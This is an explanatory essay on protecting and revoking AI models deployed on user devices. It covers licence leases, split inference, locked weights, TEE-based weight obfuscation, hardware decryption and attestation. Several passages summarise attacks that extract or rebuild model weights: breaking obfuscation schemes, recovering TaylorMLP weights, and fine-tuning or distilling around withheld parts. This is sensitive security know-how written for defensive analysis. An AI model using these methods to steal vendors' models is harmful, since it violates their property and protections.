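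A permanent closure is more serious. Google will shut down its Widevine Cloud License Service on 13 April 2027, according to Jauch's *Widevine Cloud License Service (CLS) Sunset*. Nagravision's *Affected by the Widevine CLS Shutdown* says the service was free and that hundreds of video platforms, broadcasters and protection companies adopted it. Both sources come from companies that sell replacements and so have a reason to stress the urgency, but customers that depend on the service must still move. Streaming companies can switch without their viewers noticing, because they can direct each player to a new server.

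A model vendor that goes out of business may have nobody left to arrange such a move. Its customers' models would then stop working as their leases ran out, even on working devices. The vendor can prevent this by issuing a final licence with no end date, which systems such as Widevine allow. It could also leave that licence with a third party, in case it closes too suddenly to issue the licence itself.

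## Keeping an essential part on a server or in secure hardware

A vendor can withdraw a model it has already delivered only if the device never had all of it. If the vendor keeps an essential part on its own server, the device needs a response from that server for each use, which the vendor can refuse, and someone who extracts everything on the device still has an incomplete model. A lease doesn't provide this protection, because the device holds everything it needs while the lease runs.

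*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that works only when the user supplies a permission signed by the owner for that particular input. If the program merely checks the signature before running the model, anyone who can read the program can remove the check and keep the model. The paper proves that a vendor could make the check inseparable from the model if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, existed for such models. But Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, regard cryptographic scrambling as impractical even for small models. So in practice, the device has to lack something that the calculation needs.

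### Running some layers on a server

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token is represented as a list of numbers called a hidden state, so a vendor can split the stack after any layer and run the pieces on different machines.

In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), the device runs the first few layers and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest and works out the next token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that also runs the last layers locally. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the user's computer runs the first two and the last two, and the cloud runs the 28 in between. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back also stay on the user's computer. Someone who copied everything on that computer would still lack the 28 layers in the cloud.

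The split makes the model slower. According to *RAC* (2026), which proposes compressing the traffic, the machines first exchange hidden states for the whole prompt and then for one token at a time. In Mistral 7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at 16 bits each. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is about 4 KB of text, the device sends 8 MB and receives 8 MB back. At 20 megabits per second, these transfers take six to seven seconds. Each new token then needs its own round trip, so if a trip takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds 15 seconds to a 300-token answer. Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips by guessing several tokens with little compute and having the full model check them together.

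Users also lose some privacy. The Mistral system keeps the text on the user's computer, and its designers reason that a cloud server without the conversion tables can't tell which tokens the hidden states represent. That may be true for a company that only rents out the server. But a vendor that trained the model has the tables and the first layers, so it could compare the hidden states it receives with those that known texts produce. If the server also computes the next token, the vendor sees the answer directly.

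A split model doesn't work offline, and it depends on the vendor staying in business. If the vendor closed, a final licence without an end date wouldn't keep the model working. The vendor would have to publish the missing layers or find someone else to run them.

In return, the vendor can refuse a device in the middle of a conversation, much as a streaming service refuses a licence, which none of the earlier methods allows. The model on that device then stops being useful, even though it arrived months earlier. The vendor doesn't need a trustworthy clock on the device, because its server checks the device again each time. But with 28 of 32 layers in the cloud, the vendor pays for most of the computing that it wanted customers' devices to do.

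### Withholding less

Refael and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, try to have the device do nearly all the work. Their method, SLIP, keeps the components of the weight matrices that contain the most information for their size on the server and puts the rest on the device. They give an example of an acceptable division, in which the server needs no more than a tenth of the time it would take to run the whole model.

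The server has to hide its intermediate results. The device's owner can choose any inputs, and each unhidden result would give them an equation containing the withheld weights, so with enough results they could solve for the weights. The server therefore adds random numbers to its results before sending them and removes their effect later, so the device receives only values that look random. The server must use new random numbers each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a related design that drew its random numbers from a fixed stock. The attack recovered all of the model's weights, layer by layer.

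SLIP does not keep the privacy of running a model locally, since the server gets both the user's input and the output. Its advantage over an ordinary cloud service is lower computing cost.

Refael and colleagues also consider the split safe only if an attacker who can send the complete model unlimited questions couldn't build a noticeably better copy by having the exposed part as well. A later paper, *SLIP-SEC* (2025), formalizes this requirement and proves that the messages between device and server reveal nothing more about the withheld weights than the model's answers do.

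That proof doesn't settle whether the weights on the device are useless by themselves. Refael and colleagues hypothesized that language models can be split safely, and tested this by fine-tuning the exposed part. Fine-tuning restored some of the lost performance, and they suggest leaving less on the device where it restores too much.

The cost of rebuilding the withheld part therefore decides whether a vendor can really revoke the model. If an attacker can replace that part cheaply, the server's refusal makes no difference to them. One way to measure this is to compare three accuracies: that of the vendor's model (*A*), the best an attacker can reach without the exposed part (*A*₀), and the best they can reach with it (*A*₁). The exposed part closes a share

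*r* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(*A* − *A*₀)

of the gap. If *r* is close to zero, the vendor has given away almost nothing. If it is close to one, the attacker no longer needs the server. The comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same data and budget.

An attacker can also use the complete model's answers to copy it. Cheng and colleagues show that the number of authorised answers sufficient to learn a task to within an average squared error *ε* is proportional to (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*², where *d* measures the complexity of the model and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. For a complex model, halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples this number. A vendor that approves every use can therefore slow such copying by limiting how many answers each customer gets, which it can't do once the whole model is on the device.

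### Locked weights

Instead of keeping the missing part on a server, the vendor can ship a damaged model and store the weights that repair it in a protected area of the device. Researchers who design such schemes call these weights a key, but anyone who copies them has copied part of the model.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called AdaLoc. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5% to zero in the shipped file. The removed values are the key, and writing them back restores the model.

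Removing such a small part does so much damage because the effect compounds across layers. The removed weights account for at least 5% of the variation in each layer's weights, and usually much more because they are the largest. Under simplifying assumptions, locking *L* layers multiplies the main term in an upper bound on the output's variation by at most 0.95^*L*. For 50 layers, that is about 8%, and the network then gives nearly the same output for every input.

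Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, remove something less visible. A weight matrix *W* is a sum of simple patterns,

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers and the strengths *σ* get smaller along the sum. LoREnc subtracts the four strongest patterns. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, four patterns take up only about 0.2% as much space as the matrix. The vendor combines them with an adapter, splits the result, and keeps one piece in secure hardware as the key. A device with both pieces gets exactly the results of the original model with that adapter.

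The table gives accuracy for AdaLoc and a CLIP score for LoREnc, whose tests mainly used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its description.

| Test | Full model | Locked model | Locked model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoc, photographs in 100 categories | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% |
| AdaLoc, photographs in 10 categories | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% |
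| AdaLoc, clothing in 10 categories | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% |
| LoREnc, pictures from descriptions | 0.267 | 0.118 | 0.231 |

Without the key, AdaLoc's networks did no better than random guessing. Attackers who fine-tuned them on up to 20% of the relevant data recovered little of the lost accuracy. However, these attackers started from the damaged network, which weakens the evidence that AdaLoc protects a model. In a separate experiment, described below, attackers fine-tuned a public vision model on 1% of the data for the same 100 categories and reached 68% accuracy without using the protected weights. The networks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the public model seems to be the better starting point for an attacker.

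The thief could probably do better by combining the two. Wang and colleagues trained their image classifiers from public models, and they acknowledge that anyone can find the missing weights because those are the ones set to zero. The thief could fill the gaps with the corresponding weights from the public model and then fine-tune. The published tests don't include this attack, and the team names attackers who exploit AdaLoc's method of choosing the key as an open question.

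LoREnc held up less well against fine-tuning. With 100 training examples the score rose only from 0.118 to 0.137, but with 100,000 it reached 0.231, about three quarters of the way back to the original. Ahn and colleagues reduced this recovery to about 40% by removing 64 patterns instead of four, but the part of the model they timed on a phone then took 28% longer to run, compared with 0.2% longer for four patterns. Withholding too little can be useless, as with NNSplitter, an earlier scheme that kept back 2,295 individual weights of the same image generator. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples restored the generator's full score.

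Both schemes assume that the key stays secret, and neither team examines what happens if it leaks. A leak would be as permanent as any other extraction, since the key and the shipped file together make a complete model. Wang and colleagues leave key rotation and revocation for future work, but point out that a new key after each update prevents the old one from unlocking the new version. However, AdaLoc's updates change only the key and leave the other 95% of the network unchanged. An attacker with an old key can keep running the old version, and would have a good starting point for rebuilding the new one.

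The key's size is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues say protected programs have around 10 MB of secure memory available. For a phone model with 3 billion parameters, a key containing 5% of the weights would hold 150 million weights, or 300 MB at 16 bits each. Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify images and text, and they note that the key for a model that generates text may be less stable.

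### Hiding the weights from the rest of the device

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor, would ideally run the whole model. On most consumer devices it is too slow and has too little memory. Designers therefore let the TEE do the light work and hand the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics processor, which the owner can observe. To keep the weights secret, the TEE disguises them first:

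1. The TEE turns the weight matrix *W* into a disguised matrix and gives it to the graphics processor.
2. The graphics processor multiplies the input *X* by the disguised matrix.
3. The TEE corrects the result to get *XW*.

The correction has to take little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a fully random matrix *R* to the weights. This hides them very well, but the TEE then has to subtract *XR*, which takes as much work to compute as *XW*. Practical schemes use simpler disguises, such as reordering the matrix's columns, rescaling them, or adding a mask with a simple structure. This simplicity makes the correction fast, but attackers can exploit it.

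Zhou and colleagues tested six such disguises on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attackers had the disguised weights, the public model the vendor had started from, and at most 1% of the task's data. Their rebuilt models averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy, depending on the disguise. Attackers with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%, and those with only the public model and the data reached 62.5%. The disguised weights therefore gave attackers 96% to 98% of the accuracy gain that the undisguised weights would have given them.

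Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the vendor's secret weights still resemble those of the public model. An attacker can use this resemblance to work out how the secret weights were disguised.

A defence called ArrowCloak was designed to remove that resemblance. Its developers published it in 2025 after showing that five popular disguises were vulnerable. By August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues had broken it using only the public model and the disguised weights, without any training data or queries to the protected model (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026). The classifiers they rebuilt agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. A much more complicated mask reduced the agreement in one test from 95.53% to 48.05%, which is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers, but it also required the TEE to store and compute more.

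These schemes change how they disguise the weights every few rounds, and Zhou and colleagues found that changing the disguise more often can help the attacker. Each new disguise covers the same weights, whereas a new content key in AACS protects a new film. An attacker who records several disguised versions can therefore compare them and separate the weights from the disguise.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which reduced their own attack to about 62%, roughly the level of an attacker without the disguised weights. They did not adapt the attack to the new defence, so they don't claim that it is secure in general. Their prototype, written in Python, is also slow. It took about 0.9 seconds to run one of the 12 blocks of BERT, a small language model, and the graphics processor's calculation accounted for only about five milliseconds of that.

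Some designs release the whole model and rely on the file format to conceal the weights. TaylorMLP replaces the weights in parts of a language model with the coefficients of a mathematical series. Users can still run the model, but up to eight times more slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22. They didn't need a public base model, because the coefficients contain enough information to solve for the weights. They also warn that a developer can't easily move a released model to another format once the first is broken.

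### Decrypting weights on the way to the processor

Encryption would avoid the weaknesses of these disguises if the decrypted weights never appeared where the device's owner could read them. But on phones and many small computers, the main processor shares memory with the accelerator that runs the model. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used administrator rights on one such computer to recover every weight of three models from the shared memory, without exploiting any flaw in the software.

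Naskar's proposed hardware, Tessera, sits between the memory and the accelerator. The weights remain encrypted in memory, and Tessera decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as they stream to the accelerator. Only the small portion in use exists as plaintext, in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor can't read. The hardware erases that portion before another program uses the accelerator.

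Decryption need not slow the model down much. Tessera encrypts the memory address together with a number specific to the model to produce random-looking bits, then combines these with the encrypted weights to recover the originals. The address is available before the data arrive, so Tessera can prepare the bits while it waits. On three test machines, preparing the bits took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 39 to 72. Naskar projects from these measurements that the accelerator would receive weights at 98.4% of the maximum speed. Nobody has built the chip yet, and the projection leaves out some of the delays of real memory.

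The keys work much as they do on a Blu-ray disc, except that the vendor encrypts the content key separately for each chip, along with the identity of the app allowed to use that key.

Naskar lists the use of a single content key per model as a limitation. If the vendor ships the same encrypted file to everyone, an attacker who extracts the content key from one chip can decrypt any copy of the file. Naskar suggests deriving a separate key for each layer, so that a leaked key would expose only that layer. This wouldn't help if an attacker obtained the key from which the layer keys are derived. Naskar also excludes attacks on the chip itself, including those that read secrets from its power use or disturb it with electrical faults.

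Tessera makes extraction harder, perhaps much harder, but the device still receives the complete model, so the vendor can withhold only the next model from a compromised chip.

Hardware of this general kind exists in data centres. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors slows most language model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is still mostly limited to recent Nvidia server chips, so it doesn't yet help a vendor whose model runs on phones.

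### Refusing keys to broken hardware

Before it sends a key, a vendor can require attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about what it is and what software it runs. The exchange is short:

1. The server sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The secure hardware signs the number together with the versions of its firmware and software, using an attestation key that the manufacturer has certified.
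3. The server checks the signature, makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the attestation key, and compares the versions with a list of known flaws.
4. If everything is in order, the server sends the content key in a form that only this hardware can unlock.

Attestation makes trust in the hardware renewable. When researchers find a flaw in SGX, Intel's TEE for PCs and servers, Intel can issue a fix and begin what it calls a recovery of the trusted computing base. Processors with the fix can then prove that they have it, and a server can refuse the rest. Android phones also have attestation keys, and Google publishes a list of the keys it has revoked. An app's server can check this list before trusting a phone's attestation.

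Attestation has the same weaknesses as copy protection for films: key thefts that nobody has noticed, keys that many devices share, and vendors that accept flawed hardware to keep their customers.

Even strict attestation protects only what the server hasn't yet sent. Suppose a vendor delivers a model in January to phones that pass every check, and researchers find a flaw in those phones' secure hardware in June. The vendor can require phones to install a fix before it sends them July's model. But an attacker can keep an unpatched phone offline, with January's encrypted model and its content key still on it, and take as long as needed to exploit the flaw. A lease that makes the phone erase the content key would help only if the key had expired before the attack.

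Servers have flaws too. *From Models to Services* lists attacks that read secrets from the side effects of a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a known limit of the technology. But a server's owner can fix it or switch it off, while an attacker who owns the phone can choose not to install a fix.

### How the cost of rebuilding changes

In all the experiments on disguised weights, the attacker had the public model from which the vendor had started. An attacker lacks that help if the vendor trains its own model from scratch and publishes nothing similar. This may be true of Apple's on-device language model, but it is not true of Google's Gemini Nano 4, which comes from the openly released Gemma 4. If Google withheld a small part of Gemini Nano 4, an attacker could fill the gap with weights from Gemma 4, and the resulting model might need little further training.

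The advantage that the withheld part protects also shrinks as free models catch up. Within a year or so, rebuilding a phone model may not be worth the effort, but the exposed part of a specialised model that nobody else reproduces could remain the best starting point for much longer.

Methods of rebuilding the model also improve, as shown by how briefly ArrowCloak remained secure, and the vendor can't replace exposed weights that attackers have already copied. Before shipping the weights, the vendor has to judge how much future attackers will be able to learn from them. It can allow for error by keeping more of the model on its server, but this requires more computing and, if the model is split by layers, leaves less of it on the device that the customer bought to run it.
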